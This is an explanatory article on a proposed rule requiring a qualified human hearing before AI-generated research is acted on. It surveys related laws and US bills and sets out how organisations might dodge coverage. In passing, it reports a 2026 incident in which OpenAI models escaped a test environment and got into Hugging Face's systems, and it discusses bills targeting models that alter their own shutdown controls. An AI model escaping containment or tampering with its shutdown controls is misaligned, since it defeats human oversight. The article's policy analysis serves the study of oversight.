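# Requiring a human hearing before AI-generated research is acted on: how to design the rule and how it fails

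## What the rule would require and what the law already demands

A human-hearing rule for research generated by artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed legal requirement that qualified people examine and approve the research before anyone uses it. It extends older duties to check work before it takes effect, such as the duty of a drug maker's quality staff to approve a batch before it leaves the factory. As of December 2026, no country appears to have enacted such a rule for research in general. Narrower laws deal with court citations, drug manufacturing, biometric identification and credit scores. Several bills in the US Congress concern AI systems that do research, but they do not address who must read the results.

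### From output to use

AI-generated research is any finding, design, proof, analysis or experimental result for which an AI system did most of the work. A contribution is one finished unit of that research, the thing someone wants to use, however many files, experiments or agent runs went into it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) Acting on research means using a contribution to change something in the world, such as a training run, a treatment, a product or a public decision. Reading a result or arguing about it at a seminar does not count.

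A hearing is a recorded proceeding, written or oral, in which named people examine a contribution and decide whether anyone may act on it. The submitter is the organisation that brings the contribution and wants to act on it. The reviewer is a person with legal authority to allow the action, refuse it or send the contribution back. A manager who clicks "approve" in a workflow tool has not held a hearing, because the click does not record what the manager looked at, and in many organisations the manager could not realistically have refused.

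FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a real case that fits these terms fairly well. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. During an inspection in October 2025, the firm told investigators that it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and the master production records that tell staff how to make each batch. The regulations require a firm to validate its manufacturing process before distributing drugs, and Purolea had not done so. When the investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that the AI agent had never told it about the requirement.

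One of those specifications might set the limits that a finished product must meet. It would count as a contribution because it is a design, and Purolea would be the submitter. The firm would begin acting on it when staff made the first batch to that specification. Before then, the rule would require the firm to stop and put the specification before a reviewer who knows what drug regulations demand and has the power to say no. The record would show who reviewed it, what they checked it against and what they decided. Many people would hesitate to call a specification research, but the sequence is the same when an agent at an AI company finds a change to a training method and engineers build it into the next model, or when an AI system proposes a dose and a hospital adopts it.

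### The reasons for a hearing, and the cost

AI systems can produce work faster than people can read it, so an error may spread far before anyone notices it. George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California, makes this argument about AI development. In a release from his office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, he says that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast". This is plausible, because a flawed result could be used to train a new model that then does the next round of research, without anyone going back to the original mistake. But the release gives no documented case of this happening. Its example is an AI system that broke out of a test environment and compromised another company's systems. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, identifies the incident behind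 the bill as the one in July 2026 in which OpenAI models got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that develops open-source AI models. That was a failure of containment, which a hearing on research results would probably not have prevented.

Better evidence that errors spread unread comes from reports that governments paid for or published. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. It had contracted to pay Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that do not exist and included a false quotation from a court judgment. In October the department posted a corrected version, which included a disclosure that the team had used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on Microsoft's Azure service.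 Deloitte agreed to give up the last instalment of its fee. It admitted that some references were wrong but did not publicly attribute them to the model, so it is likely but not established that the model caused the errors.

In November 2025, false citations turned up in a second Deloitte report, a health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the report, only to support a small number of research citations. The White House's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 cited studies that did not exist, which officials blamed on formatting. Journalists found that some of the report's web addresses contained markers that OpenAI's tools leave behind. These point to AI use somewhere in the work but don't show who used it or for what.

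In each case, outsiders found the problem after publication by looking up the references. A reviewer with library access could have done the same beforehand in an afternoon. That supports requiring a hearing, but invented references are about the easiest flaw to catch, and these cases don't show whether reviewers would catch a subtle statistical error or an experiment that measured the wrong thing.

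A separate argument for a hearing is that it makes a named person accountable for the decision. No court can fine an AI system or take away its licence, and when an agent has done most of the work, it may be hard to say which employee is responsible for the result. FDA takes a similar position with Purolea on outside contractors, holding the owner responsible for drug quality regardless of the firm's agreements with a contract facility. But a submitter under pressure can hire somebody to sign and then point to the signature. Approving work without the examination that the approval certifies is rubber-stamping, and a rule that led to a lot of it would be worse than no rule, because outsiders would believe that someone had checked the work.

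For people worried about AI development, the most important argument for a hearing is that people need to understand the research they approve. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, policy director at an institute that wants compulsory audits of the leading AI developers. She says more powerful models are harder to oversee, and "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." Purser is an advocate, and she is talking more about how models behave than about the research they produce. Still, AI companies report that their systems do a growing share of their research, and if staff approve results they can't follow, they will eventually lose the ability to direct the work. A hearing requires at least one person to understand a contribution well enough to rule on it. A comprehension audit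 would go further by having independent examiners question the responsible staff aloud.

Purolea is a small example of what happens when that understanding is missing. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, told Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, that the faults were rudimentary and that nobody at Purolea knew enough about manufacturing rules "to know what AI is telling you is wrong". Purolea may never have had that knowledge, in which case AI did not erode it. Either way, a duty to review would have achieved little there unless it also specified who was fit to review.

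The drawback of the rule is delay. Most contributions are presumably sound, but all of them would have to wait for a hearing. The example laboratory is an invented organisation, with made-up figures, whose AI systems finish 1,000 contributions a month. If the law required a hearing for each, the laboratory would have to hold nearly 50 every working day, and a treatment that works would wait behind dozens of trivial software changes.

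A rough inequality helps to locate the disagreement. Let *p* be the share of contributions with a harmful flaw, *c* the chance that a hearing catches the flaw, *H* the harm it would otherwise do, and *K* the average cost of a hearing, counting both the reviewers' time and the benefit lost while sound work waits. The rule pays for itself when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *K*.

Suppose one contribution in fifty has such a flaw and reviewers catch half of them. Then *p* × *c* is 0.01, and for a hearing to be worthwhile, the harm from the average flaw must be more than a hundred times the burden of the hearing. A change to a widely used drug could easily meet that condition, but a tweak to an internal dashboard almost never would. A uniform rule is therefore hard to defend, and the serious proposals vary the depth of the hearing with the stakes. Nobody has good values for *p*, and *c* depends heavily on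 who reviews and how long they get.

The political objection is broader. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out compulsory licensing before new models are released, and that critics of stricter controls fear for American competitiveness. House Speaker Mike Johnson has argued that Congress is less qualified than the developers to understand the technology in detail, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. His argument is a reason not to write technical standards into a statute. It is a weaker objection to a rule that requires only that qualified reviewers make a technical judgement, and leaves that judgement to them.

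### The nearest law

California comes closest to requiring a named person to check AI output before use, though only for lawyers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central provision, as published in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), prohibits court filings from containing any citation that an attorney responsible for submitting them "has not personally verified".

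The duty covers every citation, whether or not an AI system supplied it. This is sensible, because a judge who finds a false citation need not investigate where it came from. The verb is less satisfactory, because the legislature removed "read" from the bill's earlier wording, "personally read and verified". A lawyer could now argue that it is enough to confirm that a case exists and that its reference is accurate, without opening the judgment. The federal appeals court for the western states asks for more. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) it warned lawyers to read everything they cite, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators Use* (2026). The gap would be larger if a drafter used the Californian wording for research, because "verified" could mean almost anything when applied to a 90-page analysis, while a citation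 is either real or not.

SB 574 also imposes a looser duty on attorneys who use generative AI. They must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs and to correct errors in any material they use. They must also disclose their use of generative AI in documents they submit to the court. Courts had sanctioned lawyers over invented citations before the bill passed, and the new citation duty is enforced through the same procedure, under which a lawyer facing a sanctions motion generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 574* (2026), attributes the bill to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges had carelessly relied on wrong output.

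California's statute also bars arbitrators, private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint, from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. WilmerHale points out that the statute leaves open whether meaningful human review can make earlier AI involvement permissible. The American Arbitration Association's rules allow an AI system, with the parties' consent, to draft an award that a human arbitrator then reviews, revises and signs. Read strictly, the statute would forbid this. A hearing on AI-generated research has the same structure, with a machine doing the work and a person ruling on it at the end, so a hearing statute should provide expressly that review at the end is enough.

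The regulation behind the Purolea letter is much older than AI agents. Under 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the federal rules on good manufacturing practice, a drug maker's quality control unit is responsible for approving or rejecting the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. FDA applied this rule to AI without new legislation. If Purolea resumes production and uses AI for its compliance work, any output or recommendation from an agent must be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality control unit.

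Those words are closer to a hearing rule than anything in SB 574. They require that any output within the field be reviewed, and cleared by someone with authority, before it is used. But a warning letter gives the agency's view of one firm's conduct and does not bind the industry as a regulation would. Purolea was also an extreme case. Investigators saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes, so the letter is poor evidence of how the agency would treat a well-run company that skimmed its AI-written documents. Richardson thinks the agency does not object to AI drafting and objected here because no one had reviewed the drafts, which seems right.

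The European Union's AI Act has the most developed rules on human oversight, but they mostly don't cover research. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss evidence against it), and disregard or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each output. A bank that uses a high-risk system to score loan applicants must have a capable overseer in place, but that overseer may let thousands of scores through without checking each one.

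The exception is Article 14(5), which requires people to examine an individual output before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, for instance software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The separation matters because two officers who look at the same screen and agree with each other add little to a check by one. EU or national law may waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where the technology will probably be used most.

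The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were to begin in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 2 then exempts most of what a hearing rule for research would cover. The Act does not apply to AI systems or models, "including their output", developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Nor does it apply to research, testing or development on an AI system before that system goes on the market or into service, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The first exemption does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a chemist uses, because the chatbot was not built solely for science. That makes little difference, since chemistry is not on the Act's list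 of high-risk uses. The second exemption covers much of the work that worries Whitesides, which is a developer's use of AI to build its next model. It may miss some of it, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and a model that already works inside the company could fall under that.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. That intervention comes after the decision and only on request, whereas the proposed rule would require a hearing before anyone acts on the research. Article 22 also protects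 only individuals whose data is processed, so it would not apply to a flawed proof or a bad training method.

Article 22 of the GDPR is useful to a drafter because it covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on how it applies when one company's score feeds into another's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay and sold them to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at what had settled the outcome rather than who had formally decided. A hearing statute could adopt the same test, so that an approval that merely followed the AI system's own recommendation would not count as a human decision. This would be hard to prove in a given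 case, because a reviewer who agrees with the system 99 times in 100 may not be checking its work, or the system may be right that often.

### Bills before Congress

The American bills on self-improving AI would regulate models, companies and disclosure. Based on the published texts and summaries, none would require a person to examine an individual piece of AI-generated research before it is used.

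The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the closest in subject. Whitesides introduced it in late August 2026 with Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina. PolicyRisk's bill tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists it as H.R. 10180 with the status "Introduced". The bill would apply through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that tests new AI models before release by agreement with their developers. NIST could not sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much of the research behind the model AI had done (U.S. House of Representatives, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, 2026). The disclosure could include an estimate of how much of this AI use took place "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model can do AI research on its own.

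The bill would measure how much AI-generated research goes without human review, but it would not require any review. A developer could report that nobody had read 90 percent of its AI-generated results and still comply. It could also decline to sign, since the Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan says that participation is voluntary and that the bill creates no new regulatory mandates. The text does not define "human review", so one company might count a two-second glance and another only a full replication, and their estimates would not be comparable. The figures would still be useful, because anyone designing a hearing rule needs to know how much AI-generated research people already read, and outsiders now depend on what the companies choose to publish.

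Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, has proposed something far more drastic. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively self-improve (roughly, that repeatedly build better versions of themselves) and models that alter their own core objectives or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency has approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of leading models, and independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to it. These details come from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, had not seen a bill by 29 September, when Khanna was still planning to introduce one.

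According to that summary, the agency would approve a kind of activity, and could do so just once. The summary includes no review of what the activity then produces, though the embedded auditors might take that on. The bill's reach would also depend on how it defines its target. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* quotes Khanna describing the target as "AI that can train itself", which he says nobody can build yet. If the bill followed that description, a company whose agents run most of its experiments while people choose the questions could carry on as before.

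Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). It would prohibit AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, and would halt work on advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. In the House version, the halt would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* mentions a "model review process" among the requirements for ending the pause. Officials would use that process to review models, and would consider the research behind them only incidentally. The Standard reports that both bills are in committee and dates the Senate bill to 23 September, while MeriTalk dates it to 3 September.

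Two other bills deal with the most capable AI systems in general. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. The bill would therefore not cover a model that does research in-house before any release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) concerns risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. An auditor under such a law might ask how a company reviews its AI-generated research, but nothing reported about the bill would require the company to have a review process.

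Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. The others may do better in the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto the bills. The Associated Press reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself, and the accord he signed with the heads of the largest AI companies in September is voluntary.

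## Deciding what is covered, and how submitters could avoid coverage

A hearing statute has to specify which research needs a hearing, what act triggers the hearing and how thorough it must be. Submitters will look for ways around each definition, since avoiding a hearing costs less than going through one.

### Which research

The rule could cover any research that used AI, only research for which AI did most of the work, or all research of a given kind, whether or not it used AI.

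A rule that applies to any AI involvement soon covers nearly everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures that Anthropic published about its own research and development. In August 2026, its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. A rule for mostly-AI work would therefore cover about a quarter of the company's research and development, while a rule for any real involvement would cover more than nine-tenths.

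The broad rule also leaves it unclear whether some uses of AI are covered. Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026) raises this problem for lawyers who use AI to review and summarise documents and then rely on the summaries in a court filing. It is unclear how far California's new duties extend to that earlier work. A scientist who finds her sources with an AI search tool would face the same uncertainty.

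A rule that covers only research done mostly by AI reserves hearings for the work that people are least likely to have understood. But someone must then determine how much of the work the AI did, and the submitter holds nearly all the evidence. A company could pass the work off as human by naming a scientist as the author when that scientist only chose the question and tidied the prose.

In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two immigration lawyers over nonexistent citations. The case shows how hard it is to prove whether AI produced a text. The lawyers blamed typing mistakes and repeatedly denied that generative AI might have produced the errors, according to the order published on FindLaw. The court concluded only that unlicensed brief writers had probably used AI, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). It didn't need certainty because,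 as WilmerHale notes, it imposed the sanctions for breaches of duties that apply however a lawyer prepares a filing.

A rule that applies whether or not AI produced the work, as SB 574's rule on citations does, removes the incentive to label AI work as human. A research statute could likewise cover all work in a defined class, such as every change to the dose of a licensed drug.

A rule that applies regardless of origin would also require hearings for human research. Checking a citation may take minutes, but examining an experiment could take days, and a university group that has never used AI would join the same queue. The main argument for requiring hearings, that machines produce work faster than people can read it, hardly applies to that group. A reasonable compromise is to require hearings for all of the most dangerous work, where a flaw matters whoever made it, and otherwise only for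 research done mostly by AI.

That compromise still needs provenance records for the lower tiers. These are logs, kept during the work, of what people asked the agents to do, what the agents did and what people changed afterwards. The statute could presume that a contribution is AI-generated unless the submitter's records show otherwise. Missing records would then count against the submitter, who could have kept them.

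Records can be incomplete or false. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when a researcher uses AI on their own machine, a company must depend on voluntary reporting, internal audits, close monitoring or detection software. They also looked for traces of AI in public code from 224 organisations. By the second quarter of 2026, they found traces in at least 17 percent of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted), a figure they treat as a minimum. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. An inspector who relied on visible traces would probably miss a great deal of AI use, although the gap between these figures doesn't measure concealment because they cover different populations.

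### Which act

Publication is a poor trigger for the rule, though easy to observe, because an organisation can use a result for years without publishing it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected AI companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Twelve of the 25 interviews included the argument that release would help competitors. The sample was small and not random, and the question was about models rather than findings, but a company that discovers a better training method has much the same reason not to publish it.

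A hearing triggered by public deployment would come too late for the same reason. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI companies use their strongest models internally before release, and that recent serious incidents involved models the public could not yet use. Training runs need their own trigger, and the hearing has to come before the run, because a flaw in a trained model may escape detection and may take another training run to remove. Since a laboratory may start hundreds of tiny test runs in a day, the trigger should apply only to runs above a set size or runs whose model somebody intends to use.

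Physical experiments and studies with people also have effects before anyone publishes. Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, describe an AI system that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 participants, analysed the results and wrote the manuscripts. Each project took about 17 hours of processing and cost about $114, apart from roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. The studies tested memory and mental imagery and were harmless, but if the system had been testing a drug, a hearing before publication would have come after 288 people had taken it.

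The Declaration of Helsinki, the international code for medical research on people, has long required a committee to approve the protocol before a study begins, as Jordan (2019) explains in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*. For an AI-designed study, the design is the contribution, and running the study is the act that needs permission. The hearing could take place alongside the ethics review, which concentrates on consent and risk to participants and may not cover whether an agent's statistical plan makes sense.

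A regulatory filing is the most convenient trigger for officials because it comes with a date, a document and a responsible person. SB 574 relies on court filings for this reason. But companies usually test a drug on people well before applying to sell it, and much research never leads to a filing. A filing trigger would probably have missed Purolea's AI-written production records, because manufacturers keep such records on their own premises.

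The statute should therefore require the hearing before internal use, a physical experiment, a training run above the threshold, deployment or a filing, whichever comes first. Publication alone would not require a hearing. The decision should specify the use it allows. A submitter with permission to test a compound on mice would need another hearing before testing it on patients.

Making internal use a trigger invites submitters to call everything exploratory. The label has a legitimate purpose, because a scientist who needed a hearing before trying out an idea would soon stop trying ideas, and the EU's AI Act exempts a good deal of research and testing on similar grounds. The answer is to define exploration by its conditions. The work stays in an isolated environment, affects nobody outside the team, supports no other project and ends by a fixed date. Once another team builds on the result,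 the exemption lapses. (An emergency exemption needs limits of the same sort, or it becomes the next label.)

Bodkin and colleagues count work as a contribution if it changes an organisation's "products or beliefs". That definition suits an auditor who can question staff, but it would be unworkable as a legal trigger. Version histories can show when one piece of code starts to depend on another, but not when an exploratory result changes somebody's mind. A head of research might read an unreviewed analysis and cancel a project because of it, and no one has a good way to put a hearing between the reading and the decision.

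### Acting, publishing and the First Amendment

A rule on acting on research is also easier to defend in American courts than a rule on publishing it. The First Amendment protects academic research, and a government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply this doctrine to proposals for classifying AI research. They use a test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified defence research. Under that test, the government can block publication only if it threatens "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

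The government has occasionally met that test. In 1979 a federal district judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so no higher court ruled on the order. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would justify such an order. A requirement that every AI-generated paper wait for a reviewer would be even harder to justify, since most of those papers threaten nobody.

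The government also could not argue that a machine's paper has no protection. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a language model as that person's speech, though they doubt that the model itself would have speech rights. Readers' rights matter too, because the Supreme Court has protected people's freedom to receive speech.

A rule on acting on research would not restrict its publication. Scientists could publish an AI-designed compound, criticise it and present it at conferences, but no one could give it to patients until a reviewer allowed it. Making and administering a drug is conduct, which governments routinely license. Courts have upheld restrictions even on software when the government was concerned with what the software does. Mark and Scher cite a ruling that sellers of automated trading programs must register with the federal commodities regulator,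 and others upholding limits on computer files for making untraceable guns. They write about model releases and classified research, so applying their reasoning to a rule on use is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The rule is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge when the act itself is speech. A medical society might act on an AI analysis by publishing treatment guidelines, and a programmer might act on an AI-generated design by posting the source code. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over encryption software, the courts protected code that an academic had used to communicate with others. The ruling does not bind courts today, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

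If a court did see the hearing as a licence to speak, the government would probably have to provide clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a judge. It would also bear the burden of justifying a refusal. That burden fits badly with a hearing, where the submitter normally has to persuade the reviewer that the work is sound. The simplest solution is for the statute to expressly exempt publication, including of guidelines and source code, and to cover the hospital or company that then uses them.

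The government might still win even if a court found that the rule restricted speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher take this as a sign that courts may accept preventing harm as a justification in AI cases. That seems plausible for a design that could help somebody make a pathogen, but much less plausible for a flawed economic forecast.

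Exempting publication is risky because anyone who reads a dangerous result can act on it. The law would apply to users in its jurisdiction, but officials would have to find them.

### Risk tiers

Research ethics boards already sort work by risk. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation for federally sponsored research on human participants, a board may exempt a low-risk study from full review or send a riskier one to all its members. The board makes this decision, not the scientist. This model has spread widely, with 11,913 human-subjects boards registered by September 2019. Jordan proposes a similar risk-adjusted structure for AI research.

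For AI-generated research, the tier should depend on how much harm a flaw could do, whether anyone could undo that harm in time, and how widely others will reuse the result. Reuse deserves more weight than ethics boards usually give it. A small error in a data-cleaning tool does little damage in one experiment, but it affects every later model that relies on the tool.

A drafter shouldn't average the three measures, because a low score for reuse would then offset a high one for lethal harm. The table gives a stricter test and an invented split of the example laboratory's 1,000 monthly contributions.

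| Tier | Test | Example | Contributions a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A flaw would do minor harm, staff could undo it within a day, and no other team relies on the result | A new chart on an internal dashboard | 700 |
| Medium | Everything that fits neither of the other tiers | A data-cleaning tool for two research teams | 250 |
| High | A flaw could do serious harm that staff could not undo in time, or many later systems would inherit it | A major change to the training data for the next main model | 50 |

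The laboratory would hold between two and three high-tier hearings each working day, which is still a lot but far more manageable than nearly 50 full hearings.

Words such as "serious" and "major" leave room for argument, but numerical limits can miss dangerous changes. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a limit on automated AI research becomes, the further it drifts from the risk. Suppose the rule puts any change to more than 10 percent of a model's training data in the high tier. That is easy to check, but a change to 1 percent could do more damage if it introduced instructions for making weapons. The statute could automatically put anything above the threshold in the high tier and let reviewers move smaller changes up.

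Submitters will also be tempted to file work in too low a tier. They can propose a tier, since they know the work best, but an independent reviewer should check a random sample of the low-tier filings. If the laboratory had misfiled 35 of its 700 low-tier contributions, a random sample of 45 would have about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of the misfiled ones.

### Splitting a change into pieces

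Numerical thresholds also give submitters a reason to split large changes into small ones. Suppose the laboratory treats a change to more than 10 percent of the training data as high-tier and a change to more than 5 percent as medium. An agent finds that replacing 20 percent of the data would improve the next model. Submitted as one contribution, the replacement is high-tier. The laboratory could instead submit ten changes of 2 percent each, describe each as minor and easy to undo, and claim the low tier for all of them.

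The laboratory would then report 710 low-tier, 250 medium-tier and 49 high-tier contributions for the month, although the model would receive the same data. If the laboratory split all 50 high-tier contributions into ten low-tier pieces each, it would report 1,200 low-tier, 250 medium-tier and no high-tier contributions.

Bodkin and colleagues define a contribution "by the purpose and effect, not by the size", so one contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Under that definition, the ten data changes are again a single high-tier contribution, because they serve one purpose and together replace 20 percent of the data. The totals then return to 700, 250 and 50.

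A submitter could invent ten different purposes, so the statute also needs a running total for each system. After the third change, the total would reach 6 percent and require a medium-tier hearing. After the sixth, it would reach 12 percent, and a high-tier hearing would have to examine all six changes together. Five of them might already be in use by then, so the reviewer would need the power to order them removed. The total can still understate the danger, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause damage when combined.

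The Declaration of Helsinki is stricter, and bars researchers from amending an approved protocol without the committee's consideration and approval. That rule works for a clinical trial with a few amendments, but it would halt work on software that changes every hour, so a running total seems the better choice here.

Even if nobody deliberately splits up a large change, a thousand unrelated improvements, each made for a legitimate reason, could gradually produce a system nobody understands. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on this kind of drift, which reviewers miss when they compare each version of the code only with the previous one. A periodic hearing on the whole system would help, but reviewers would be inspecting a product rather than deciding on a piece of research, and they might not be able to trace a fault to the contribution that caused it.

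Aggregating by purpose also prevents the opposite trick of bundling fifty unrelated changes into one contribution in the hope that the reviewer will skim it. A limit on the number of submissions would make bundling more tempting.

### Work abroad, hidden projects and open models

Submitters could avoid a rule based on where research takes place by moving the research to another country. A rule on acting on the research would still apply, at least while the results are used in the home country. An American hospital that adopts a dose worked out by an AI system in Singapore is acting in the United States and would need a hearing there.

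A statute could also make the hearing a condition of federal grants and contracts, much as the Common Rule ties its requirements to federal sponsorship. Jordan notes that the Common Rule applies to projects sponsored by 18 federal agencies and departments, whether in the United States or abroad, and that foreign institutions accept the same terms as American ones.

The rule is harder to apply to a company that conducts its research and trains its model abroad, then sells access to American customers. Congress could require hearing records as a condition of sale, but a regulator can't easily tell from a finished model which research went into it, and would have to trust the company's list. Only an agreement between governments is likely to cover a company that takes no American money and sells nothing in the United States.

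Some projects won't appear in any records. Bodkin and colleagues concede that covert work can escape their audits, but argue that advanced AI research needs so much computing power that existing controls inside AI companies would reveal it. An auditor could compare the list of declared projects with the company's computer usage logs and ask about anything unexplained. This should work well against a rogue team, but less well against senior managers who wanted to hide a project, since they also control the logs.

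Tracking computing power also would not help detect cheap research. The system that Wehr and colleagues built costs about $114 a project, too little to stand out on an electricity or cloud bill. One researcher who spoke to Field and colleagues called verifying compliance with limits on automated AI research "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. They are probably right about small-scale research in ordinary laboratories, and there the rule would have to depend on whistleblowers and on penalties after violations.

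There is no known good way to stop submitters from avoiding the rule by using openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people with suitable hardware can run it in private and keep no records. Bodkin and colleagues exclude this threat from their proposal, although they cite a public project that already runs automated research without human review of the intermediate steps. They reason that serious self-improvement requires frontier models, huge datasets and vast computing power, which only a few companies have. That is a fair reason to start with those companies, but it offers little reassurance about chemistry or computer security, where a single result from a modest machine could cause harm.

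The duty to hold a hearing would still apply to anyone who acted on such a result, and an existing checkpoint, such as an ethics board or a drug regulator, could demand the record. Without a checkpoint, officials would usually learn of the use only after it had done damage. Congress could instead restrict the release of the models. Mark and Scher think such a law could survive a First Amendment challenge, partly because weights are instructions to a machine rather than a way for people to exchange ideas. But the law could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

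## Choosing who may act as reviewer

A statute that requires a hearing must also say who can conduct it. The reviewer must know the subject well enough to find a flaw, be independent of the submitter, and have the authority to stop the work. The EU AI Act requires human overseers to have "competence, training and authority", but not independence. That omission may be tolerable for a bank employee who oversees a credit model, but a reviewer of AI-generated research could delay their own employer's next product.

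A reviewer needs all three of these qualities. A laboratory's head of training knows the work and can halt it, but usually wants it to go ahead. An official with no background in the field can be neutral and have the power to halt the work, but may approve anything that reads well.

### Competence

American engineering law has the most useful wording on competence. A licensed engineer who seals the plans for a building or a bridge vouches that they were in "responsible charge" of the work. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislatures from the national council of engineering licensing boards, defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision". Alabama also requires the engineer to have made the technical decisions and to take legal responsibility for the work, according to a survey of state rules by the law firm Baker Donelson.

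If "responsible charge" is read literally, nobody has it over research that agents carried out overnight in several hundred runs. A scientist may have set the question and read the summary while the agents made most of the decisions. The reviewer comes in only after the work is finished. A hearing statute could require the submitter to name the person who directed the work, but it needs a different test for who may review it.

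California has a rule for engineers that would also suit reviewers. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1* requires an engineer who signs documents to be able to answer questions about them from other licensed engineers. Caltrans (2022), the state's transport department, explained that a person's place in the management hierarchy has nothing to do with being in responsible charge of engineering work, unless that person exercises independent engineering judgement. By the same logic, a vice-president for research would not qualify as a reviewer by title alone. A regulator could have two specialists question a prospective reviewer for an hour about how he or she would check a sample contribution.

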